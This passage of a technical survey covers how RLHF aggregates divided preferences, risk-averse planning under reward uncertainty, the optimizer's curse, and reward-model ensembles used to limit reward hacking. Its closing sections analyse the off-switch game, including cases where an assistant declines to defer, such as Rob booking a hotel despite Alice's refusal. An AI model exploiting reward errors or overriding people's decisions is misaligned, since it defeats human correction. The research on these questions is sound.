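Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is an average over people, but of percentiles instead of rewards. A person's percentile for an option is the share of options they like less. This fixes the scale, so a person's top option gets the same credit whether it is slightly better than the rest or saves their life.

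Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose including the information lowers reward by 1 unit for 80 percent of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 percent. Average reward rises by 1.2 units, but users prefer the answer without the information in 80 percent of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that ignoring the intensity of preferences can also protect people, since a small group with extreme preferences can dominate an average.

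The two rules agree if each option's reward varies between people only through independent noise with the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every option. The fitted scores then rank the options by average reward. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because it matters far more to some people than the alternatives do.

A compromise can win a Borda count even when another option has a higher average reward. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people give long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third give short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0, and the rest give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. With β = 1, however, medium summaries win 50.3 percent of their comparisons and rank first.

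Shirali and colleagues found a similar case in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although it was no group's favourite, while the average ranked "not at all likely" highest. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner.

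A Borda count can also overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, although three of the five prefer blue to red. Whether this is a mistake depends on how strongly they feel, which the rankings don't show.

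People who know the rule may have a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the four-action example, D beats B by 1.80 points to 1.75. If the R1 group claimed to prefer B to A, B would rise to 2.15 and win, and the group would get a reward of 7 instead of −10. If the rule averaged reported rewards instead, members of the R3 group could multiply all their rewards by ten and get D, which they value at 6, rather than B, which they value at 1.

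### What pooled comparisons leave out

Designers who want the average can't compute it from the same data alone. One commuter's mistakes reveal the scale, but pooled data don't show whether choices vary because people disagree or because each person makes mistakes. For example, a 73 percent share for the direct train could come from 100 commuters of whom 73 always take it and 27 never do.

Even if the Boltzmann model is right for each individual, a 50 percent win rate is compatible with very different averages. Everyone may be indifferent, or a quarter of people may prefer the first answer by 4 units and the rest the second by 0.67, which makes the first answer better by 0.5 on average. Swapping the two answers gives a population, also with a 50 percent win rate, in which the second is better by the same amount. No method that uses only anonymous comparisons can therefore always recover the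 order of the averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for people who never make mistakes.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can lower the average reward. They assume that every user's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and calculate the worst-case ratio of the best possible average reward to the average a method achieves. With one comparison per user, every method has a ratio of at least about β/2 for some population. At β = 5, this means that every method gets at most about 40 percent of the best average for some population. The Borda count's worst-case ratio is at least about β and at most a constant multiple of β². If developers also limit how far the language model may move from its reference version, the worst-case ratio for standard training can grow exponentially with β.

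Nash learning from human feedback reaches the β/2 limit in both settings. It looks for a policy that does as well as possible in comparisons against any rival policy, choosing at random between answers if necessary. The guarantee covers worst-case average reward in hard populations, so it doesn't mean Nash learning does better everywhere. In the four-action example it would choose D, which beats every other action in 60 percent of comparisons.

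Halpern and colleagues report that when it is known who made each comparison, two comparisons per person can be enough, under mild conditions, to identify the mix of preferences in a population. A designer can then maximise the average or any other measure of welfare. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect the problem when nobody recorded who answered or why. Their models predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. If people disagree, the spread remains even with unlimited data. They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but 53% when the two were combined.

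### Later qualifications of the Borda result

The Borda result applies to an ideal case in which the reward model can give every answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features cannot always reproduce the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a worse failure, in which such a model ranks one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons.

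The result also depends on how developers collect and process comparisons. If they take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model, as many do, the result follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat. Blue would then win in the colour example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that standard training respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. None of these versions accounts for how much people care, so they change the voting rule without producing the average reward.

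### People who differ only by noise

People may share the same basic preferences and differ only by random variations, which is a case between one person and a divided population. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, suppose that each teacher's reward weights are a common set of weights plus independent noise, and that each teacher acts optimally on their own weights. If an IRL algorithm matches the average behaviour of enough teachers, its policy earns about as much under the common weights as copying a teacher picked at random. Under fairly weak assumptions about the noise, the gap between that policy's reward and the best policy's is bounded.

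The shortfall can remain however many teachers there are, because the learner sees only their actions. If it knew their weights, it could average out the noise. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a choice between three actions in which one is best by the common standard, yet each is optimal for exactly a third of the teachers. The best action scores moderately on two features, while each of the others scores highly on one and slightly below zero on the other. Relabelling the features gives two such cases in which the teachers behave identically but the best action differs, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case than copying a random teacher.

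## Acting cautiously when the possible reward functions disagree

An assistant that maximises expected reward is indifferent between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 20 or −10, so it needs only the mean reward function. A designer may want more caution because some losses may be too severe for gains elsewhere to offset, or because the posterior may be wrong.

### Worst cases, regrets and bad tails

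The simplest cautious rule picks the action whose lowest possible reward is highest. In the four-action example this is C, whose reward is 4 whichever candidate is true. The rule ignores probabilities, so although B loses to C only because B is worth 1 under R3, the assistant would still choose C if the probability of R3 were one in a million.

Under minimax regret, the assistant picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 5 for B and 6 for C, so it picks B. It can lower its largest expected regret to 4 by choosing at random, with probability 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C.

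Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst given fraction of cases, so it takes account of probabilities. Over the worst quarter, B averages 1, because R3 has a probability of exactly 25 percent. If R3 had 5 percent and R2 still had 35, B's worst quarter would average 5, and B would overtake C. With the original probabilities, B also overtakes C if the designer averages over at least the worst 62 percent of cases.

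| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | −10 | 1 | 4 | −10 | C |
| Largest regret | 18 | 5 | 6 | 20 | B |
| CVaR, worst quarter | −10 | 1 | 4 | −10 | C |
| Half mean, half CVaR | −6 | 3.08 | 4 | −4.85 | C |

The worst-case rule and CVaR both depend on the zero point of each candidate's rewards, which behaviour doesn't reveal. If all four rewards under R1 were 8 lower, the regrets would stay the same, but B's lowest reward would be −1 and C's −4, so both rules would switch to B.

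Regret has a different weakness because it depends on the other actions available. Suppose there is a fifth action, worth 10 under R3 and −20 under R1 and R2. B's regret under R3 rises to 9 and C's only to 6, so minimax regret now selects C, even though the fifth action is a terrible choice.

### Measuring the tail with sampled reward functions

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) estimate how badly a policy could plausibly do in tasks with many steps. They sample reward functions from the posterior, compute the policy's regret under each, sort the results and read off a high percentile, the value at risk. To allow for the limited number of samples, they go slightly further up the list. With 1,000 samples, their 95 percent confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th. This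 calculation assumes that the samples are independent, but successive samples from a method like PolicyWalk are not.

They tested the bound on a driving simulator, using one demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random without hitting anything. They compared it with a worst-case bound, which assumes that the reward depends only on the feature where the policy differs most from the demonstration.

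| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on regret | Value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right-hand lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy spends more time in the right-hand lane than the demonstrator did. Some reward function penalises this heavily, though it is very improbable given the demonstration. The value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly because it gives such improbable reward functions little weight.

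Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. In a small navigation task, one demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones but not by how much. The most likely reward function made red only slightly worse, so its policy crossed red squares. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one state at a time, always choosing the change that most reduced the 99th-percentile regret, and the final policy avoided red squares.

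Value at risk ignores how bad things get beyond the chosen percentile. In the four-action example, D has no regret at the 60th percentile and a regret of 20 just above it. CVaR avoids this problem. Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), which Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik introduced in 2020, chooses the policy that maximises

λ × expected return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

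where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the mean, and at λ = 0 only the bad tail counts. With the worst-quarter CVaR, B scores 5.15λ + (1 − λ) and C always scores 4, so B wins only when λ exceeds about 0.72.

BROIL can find the best policy without trying each one, because the CVaR of a policy's value V over the worst fraction q of cases is the highest value, over all thresholds t, of

t − E[max(0, t − V)] / q

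For B, with q = 0.25, this is 1 at any threshold from 1 to 6. Since V is linear in the expected visits to each state, the problem becomes a linear program with one extra variable for each sampled reward function. Solving it still takes more computation than planning once for the mean.

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) also trained policies to maximise CVaR over the worst tenth of the posterior, using the 100 random maps where they tested the mean. They took the posterior from ValueWalk samples, from QVIRL (their own Gaussian approximation) and from the overconfident AVRIL. A random policy again scores 0, and the best policy under the true rewards scores 100. The last two columns use the ValueWalk posterior for every policy.

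| Posterior used for planning | Aim | True return | Expected return | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the accurate posterior, caution made almost no difference to the true return. With QVIRL, it lowered the expected return by 17 points and improved the tail by less than one. With AVRIL, it improved every measure in Bajgar and colleagues' table, including the expected return, although they write that maximising CVaR lowered the mean return for all methods. The cautious AVRIL policy still earned about half as much as a policy that maximised the mean of a better posterior.

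### Terrain the designer never considered

A posterior can be wide because the evidence doesn't cover some part of the world. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies this for reward functions that people write by hand. It treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in the context of the environment the designer had in mind. A candidate for the true reward function is more probable if the written one leads to behaviour in that environment that scores well under the candidate.

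Suppose a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The weight on lava made no difference to the robot's behaviour in the designer's environment, which had no lava. Every possible weight therefore explains the written reward function equally well, so the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior. If crossing the lava is worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability and going around is worth −2, a robot that plans for the mean goes straight across, and one that plans for the worst case goes around.

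The test in *Inverse Reward Design* uses a grid of this kind, where the true aim is to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The robot avoided the lava in two versions where it had a feature that identified lava, and in two harder ones where it had to reason without one from raw observations of the terrain. But the method doesn't detect danger, and a robot that plans this way would go around a harmless carpet for the same reason.

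How cautious a robot is depends on how it defines the worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several definitions, including the worst reward in each state and the worst total over a whole trajectory. Suppose a route crosses one gravel square and one sand square, and either gravel is worth 4 and sand −4, or the other way round. The route is worth 0 in both cases, but a robot that assumes the worst for each square separately values it at −8.

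Another version measures every reward against a baseline, which removes the problem of unknown zero points. It also favours the baseline, so the rule is only as sensible as the baseline itself. If C is the baseline in the four-action example, C scores 0 under every candidate, and another action can beat it only by being better under all three. None is, so the assistant picks C. If B is the baseline, the assistant picks B.

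Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which the risk-averse choice depends on how many standard deviations the agent subtracts from the reward. An agent on a small grid knows the reward of every square except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It watches one demonstration that is consistent with either crossing the unknown square or avoiding it. The agent then starts next to that square, which lies on the shorter route to the goal. Under the mean reward function, crossing is worth 8.0 and going around 5.2, so it crosses. If it subtracts two standard deviations, crossing is worth only 2.7, so it goes around. Subtracting one would make the two routes almost equal, and the posterior doesn't determine whether to subtract one or two.

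### The optimizer's curse

Caution can also correct a statistical error. Suppose an assistant rates ten routes whose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each rating has an independent error with the same distribution. The highest rating is 2.18 on average, but the route that gets it is worth only 1.09 on average, because choosing the highest rating favours overrated routes. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

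*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected disappointment. Leaving aside errors common to all the options, it is

(1 − h²) σ κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. Here h² is 0.5, σ is 1.41 and κ is 1.54 for ten routes. With 100 routes, κ is 2.51 and the disappointment grows to 1.77. One option is enough to produce the effect if people adopt it only when it looks good. If a change does harm of size e and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, the changes that pass the test look better than they are by 1.53e on average.

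An assistant with a correct posterior doesn't have this problem. In the example, the posterior mean of each route is half its rating, so the assistant expects 1.09 from the best one and on average gets it. This holds for any number of routes, because the posterior mean is already the expected value given all the data, and choosing on the basis of the same data adds no information.

The correction can also change which option the assistant picks. Suppose route X has a rating of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, and route Y has a rating of 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The posterior means are 0.6 for X and 1.6 for Y. An assistant would pick X if it acted on the raw ratings but Y if it acted on the posterior means.

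A reward model fitted by maximum likelihood makes no such correction, so a search for high scores tends to find answers whose scores are too high, which is one source of reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds this effect for best-of-n selection, where the highest-scoring of K answers is chosen. If the errors have a variance of at most v and no heavy tails, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any offset shared by all answers to the prompt. For v = 1, the bound is 2.1 with 10 answers and 3.7 with 1,000. The chosen answer can fall short of the best one in the sample by up to twice this bound on average.

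### Rules for combining reward models

Developers rarely have a real posterior over reward models. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common substitute is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained from different random starting points and sometimes on different samples of the data. Developers use the variance of the models' scores for an answer as the measure of uncertainty. Alternatives include a Gaussian approximation around a single fitted model, and models that predict both a mean and a variance.

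Three common ways of using an ensemble are to train on the average score, on the minimum score, or on the average minus a multiple of the variance. In the four-action example, applying the third rule to the posterior changes the choice from B to C when the multiple exceeds 0.19. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, trace all three rules to work by Coste and colleagues, who found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* also found that ensembles help, but that the minimum can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

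Newer results don't settle which rule is best. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained four language models with each rule and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those from their own method, InfoRM, which forces the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each rule won against InfoRM on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, counting each tie as half a win.

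| Language model | Single reward model | Average | Minimum | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3 | 39.0 | 43.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8 | 39.4 | 41.2 | 37.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 41.0 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6 | 45.6 | 38.8 | 39.2 |

Every ensemble did better than a single reward model. The minimum was the strongest rule for both Llama models, and the average was the strongest for Mistral and Qwen. The same pattern appeared on the other three sets of prompts. No two ensembles were compared directly, but the differences are large enough that a developer couldn't safely pick a rule from results on someone else's model. Averaging the weights of the reward models, as Ramé and colleagues proposed, did worse than all three rules on Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, scoring 34.9, 29.7 and 32.6 percent respectively.

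On two sets of prompts that test harmlessness, a single reward model did better than any of the ensembles when the developers also penalised the language model for moving away from its starting point. It did worse than all of them on AlpacaFarm. On the harmlessness prompts, staying close to known behaviour apparently mattered more than how the scores were combined.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also uses the minimum, in a form of training that has no separate reward model. Instead, the language model's probability for an answer, compared with its starting version's, implies a reward for that answer. The method trains several language models and gives each answer the lowest reward that any of them implies.

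A fuller model of the uncertainty can predict people's choices better than an ensemble does. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, a single reward model built on the small language model Gemma 2B predicted 68.8 percent of people's choices correctly after training on 40,000 comparisons. An ensemble reached 69.9 percent and the Bayesian model 74.2 percent. The Bayesian model also favors rewards that depend on only a few features, which may explain some of its lead.

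### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three ensemble rules from one expression. They imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution p of an answer's reward with a worse one, Q, but pays for the change. The price is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far Q departs from p. This β is a price, and is unrelated to the β that describes how reliably a person chooses. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts probability towards low rewards. The answer's reward after the adversary has acted, including the price paid, is

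−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

As β grows, the penalty for changing the distribution increases and the result approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the result approaches the minimum. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

In the four-action example, C scores 4 at any β because its reward is certain. When the assistant evaluates B at β = 5, the adversary raises the probability of R3 from 25 to 50 percent. B still scores 4.47, so the assistant picks it. At β = 2, the adversary raises the probability of R3 to 84 percent, B scores 3.42, and the assistant picks C. The assistant's choice changes at a β of about 3.

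Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal formula as a default when an ensemble has only a few members, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from so few. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71 percent with five members. But the normal formula can be too cautious at small β. At β = 0.5 it gives B a score of −0.78, although B is worth at least 1 under every candidate and its exact score is 1.69.

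To avoid a second setting, the paper uses the same β for the adversary and for the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting version. It says the two values have different roles and needn't be equal. The argument is purely theoretical, and the paper has no experiments testing whether using the same value works.

### Why uncertainty doesn't earn a bonus

The same paper derives a second formula with the signs reversed,

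β log E[exp(r/β)]

which raises the score of an uncertain answer above its mean. Hahami and colleagues call this the "Bayesian-optimal" use of an uncertain reward model when robustness is not a concern. It would mean that an assistant without any special fear of error should prefer uncertain answers.

The formula comes from treating decisions as inference. The event "this answer is optimal" is assigned probability exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward and applying Bayes' rule gives a policy proportional to π₀(a) E[exp(r/β)], where π₀ is the reference policy. When the reward is known, this is the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty.

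When the reward r is unknown, the two differ. The original training problem maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π₀. The divergence doesn't depend on r, and the expected reward is linear in r, so averaging the objective over the posterior replaces r with its mean μ. The Bayesian solution is therefore the policy proportional to π₀(a) exp(μ(a)/β), which uses the plain mean with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

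The difference is large in the four-action example. At β = 2, the optimistic formula scores A at 8.17, D at 6.37, B at 6.06 and C at 4, so A comes first even though its expected reward is −2. If the reference policy picks each action equally often, the optimistic policy has an expected reward of 0.22, compared with 1.86 for choosing at random and 4.39 for the policy based on the mean.

The mistake is to condition on success. Given that A turned out to be optimal, the probability of R1 rises from 40 to 99.99 percent, but choosing A doesn't make R1 any more likely. The calculation is correct for the imagined event, and it would suit someone who valued outcomes exponentially, but it isn't the right Bayesian calculation for maximising the usual objective.

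An assistant may have a good reason to try uncertain actions if it will learn from the results. That reason depends on future decisions, which neither formula includes.

### The price of caution

The same argument about expected value counts against cautious rules. Choosing C instead of B gives up 1.15 in expected reward. Research on off-policy learning, which trains a policy on a log of another policy's choices, has made this objection precise. For example, an online shop might record which products it recommended and which ones customers bought. A greedy learner recommends the product with the highest estimated reward, while a pessimistic learner first subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) notes that the two learners make the same recommendations if the margin is equal for every product.

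Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, proves that no policy, pessimistic or otherwise, does better on average than one that chooses the action with the highest posterior mean reward. The average is over the possible environments and the data each might produce. The proof assumes that the prior is right, and Aouali leaves open what guarantees hold when it is wrong.

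Results that don't assume a prior favor pessimism instead. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) shows that a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy that the log covers well. The corresponding guarantee for greedy learners requires every action to stay reasonably frequent throughout the log. This matters when the log has thousands of actions, most of them rare, because the highest raw estimate then probably belongs to a rare action whose few logged rewards happened to be high.

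These results conflict less than they seem to, because subtracting a margin for uncertainty has some of the same effect as using a prior. For the two routes above, subtracting one standard deviation from the raw ratings leaves 1 for X and 1.5 for Y, so a pessimistic learner picks Y, as would a learner using the posterior mean. But subtracting a margin from a posterior mean that already includes a good prior corrects the same error twice. The two methods also treat unfamiliar options differently. A prior gives a new product with no sales the average for its type, which may be high, while a pessimistic learner avoids the product until someone else has tried it.

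The best reply to the case against caution is that priors and models are often wrong. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) study Meta's online experiments, which use the same data to choose a treatment and to estimate its effect. They warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after a treatment has been selected, and they adjust the correction for each experiment to limit the error a wrong prior causes.

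*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows how a model can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad decision. It fits a straight line through the origin to the effects of treatments of strength 0 to 1. The line slopes upwards, so the model recommends full strength, where the real benefit is zero. The average error can still be small because the model is badly wrong only near the top of the range, which is where the optimiser picks the treatment. Randomly assigning treatments and checking the model on separate data don't prevent this.

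Caution helps in such cases only if the uncertainty estimate is large where the model is wrong. A straight line fitted to plenty of data has narrow error bars everywhere, including at full strength. The AVRIL results are more encouraging, although they come from one set of small maps. A cautious policy gained 59 points of true return there even though the posterior it used was plainly too narrow.

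For ensembles, Afrin and Shihab prove that this limit can't be removed using the models' scores alone. They split each reward model's error into a part that all the models share and a part specific to that model. Disagreement between the models reflects only the specific part. The shared part could be any size, because adding an amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If three reward models each give a long, empty answer 2 points too many, their variance is zero, and the average, the minimum and the average minus the variance all overrate it by 2.

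Length is a realistic example. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* includes a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer. The single reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with length. The Bayesian model reduced the correlation to 0.12 by changing what the rewards could depend on, which combining the scores of similar models wouldn't have done.

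Detecting shared errors takes evidence from outside the ensemble, and one outside judge isn't enough to measure them. Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes by that judge look exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. With two judges whose mistakes are independent, the judges' errors cancel out of the calculation, so the shared error can be measured. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining very different sources, such as an exact checker and a separate judge model. For an assistant serving one person, the obvious outside source is that person, and the assistant can ask them instead of avoiding whatever it is unsure about.

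## Keeping the whole posterior in order to ask, defer and learn

In the four-action example, an assistant that has to act at once does best with B, whose expected reward is 5.15. If it could first find out which reward function is true, it would choose A under R1 and D under R2 or R3, and earn 8.3 on average. A question that identifies the true reward function is therefore worth up to 3.15, which equals B's expected regret. The assistant should ask if the person's lost time and annoyance would subtract less than that from the reward.

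An assistant that treats a point estimate as certain gives asking a value of zero. If it uses the MAP estimate, it expects 10 from A and expects any answer to confirm R1, so it takes A without asking. A is actually worth −2 on average, and the question would have been worth 10.3. If it uses the mean reward function, it picks the best immediate action, B, but it never asks either. The mean is enough to choose between the four actions, but not to decide whether to ask first.

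### What a question is worth

To calculate the value of a question, the assistant updates the posterior for each possible answer and finds the expected reward of the best action. It then averages these rewards over the answers and subtracts 5.15, the expected reward it can get without asking.

| Question | Best action after "yes" | Best action after "no" | Expected reward | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
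| Is R1 true? | A | D | 8.30 | 3.15 |
| Is R2 true? | D | B | 5.85 | 0.70 |
| Is R3 true? | D | B | 6.40 | 1.25 |

A question is valuable only if the answer might change what the assistant does. Asking about R1 is worth as much as knowing everything because, although a "no" leaves both R2 and R3 possible, D is the best action under either. Asking about R2 removes more uncertainty than asking about R3 (0.93 bits against 0.81), but it is worth little more than half as much.

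The value of asking about R1 falls quickly if the person sometimes answers wrongly. An error rate of 10 percent reduces it from 3.15 to 1.32, and a rate of 20 percent reduces it to 0.20. Above about 22 percent it is zero, because the assistant would choose B whatever the answer.

A free question never has negative value for an assistant that maximises expected reward. The assistant can still take B whatever the answer, so its best action after each answer is at least as good as B given that answer, and the average expected reward is at least 5.15. I. J. Good proved the general theorem in 1967. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is often computationally intractable, so a real system can only approximate it. The theorem can also fail for agents that focus especially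 on the worst case, because they give extra weight to the risk of misleading evidence and so sometimes prefer not to learn.

### The off-switch game

Letting someone stop an action is also a way of asking about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot considering one action, which is worth an unknown amount U to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0.

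A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. For every possible U, that is at least U and at least 0. Averaging over the robot's beliefs gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. When E[U] is positive, the gain from waiting equals the average loss that the person prevents, and when E[U] is negative, it equals the average benefit of the actions the person lets through.

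Neth works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and believes that its value to her is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel first, Alice accepts with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so waiting for her answer is worth 18 on average.

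The argument depends on a link between the person's decision and U. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would yield a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which is never better than the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the robot can't just plan for the mean reward here, because the person's decision is evidence about U.

### When the person makes mistakes

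People sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the gain from waiting is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the overruling were random. When the person allows better actions more often, the first term offsets this loss, and the offset grows with the robot's uncertainty.

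*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives a formula for a person who misjudges each option by a normally distributed error. The table applies this formula to an action with an expected value of 1, when doing nothing is worth exactly 0. Acting at once is worth 1 in every row.

| Standard deviation of the assistant's belief | Value of waiting, person never errs | Value of waiting, errors with standard deviation 1 |
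|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.26 |

If the person makes mistakes, waiting helps only if the standard deviation of the assistant's belief is above about 1.3. An assistant with no uncertainty expects the person to stop a good action 24 percent of the time and expects no benefit in return.

Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant without uncertainty never defers to a person who makes such errors. The assistant believes it knows the better option, and the person sometimes picks the other one, so deferring can only lower the expected value. The proof requires only that the assistant's beliefs have no spread, so it also applies when the assistant's single estimate is wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains an earlier version of the proof.

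They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function for a person and 30 noisy preferences generated from it. The assistant inferred the utility function in one of four ways and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. With the MAP estimate, it never deferred. The other three methods also represented uncertainty. The Laplace approximation puts a normal distribution around the MAP estimate, expectation propagation fits a normal distribution by matching means and covariances, and sampling draws from the posterior without a normal approximation. These three methods led to relatively similar decisions, and those based on sampling were closest to optimal.

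The proof guarantees the MAP result. The small difference between the other three methods is more useful, because the Laplace approximation needs only the MAP estimate and the curvature of the posterior around it. A designer who can compute a MAP estimate for a small set of preferences can probably also build an assistant that sometimes asks. However, the simulation counted decisions and did not measure how much reward each method lost.

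Whether an assistant without uncertainty loses by deferring depends on the type of mistake the person makes. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person who can't tell two options apart when their values are close but otherwise chooses correctly. The assistant then loses nothing by deferring when the values are far apart. Benavoli and colleagues add that people who have to choose between options they find incomparable may answer differently on different days. This looks like error to the assistant, which weakens its reason to defer. Developers who force annotators to pick one of two answers may therefore make them look less reliable than they are.

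If each message burdens the person, an assistant that is certain of their preferences won't defer to them, even if they never make mistakes.

Making the assistant as uncertain as possible doesn't solve all these problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of the person's preferences and varied how uncertain the robot was. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

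### Listening without obeying

A second version of the hotel example shows that even a small chance of human error can remove Rob's reason to defer. Rob now believes that the hotel's value to Alice is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and proposing it is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, proposing is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. With the original range of −40 to 60, Rob would still ask at error rates up to about 31 percent.

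Good's theorem still holds here, because deferring and learning are different. An assistant that defers has to accept the answer, while one that only listens can still act against it. With an error rate of 2 percent, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, but it would book the hotel even if she said no. Her "no" would probably be a real objection, but a hotel she doesn't want would leave her only 5 worse off on average, while one she refused by mistake would leave her 45 better off. Neth calls this "cold comfort". The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, but whether Rob obeys now depends on its prior, which may be just as hard to get right.

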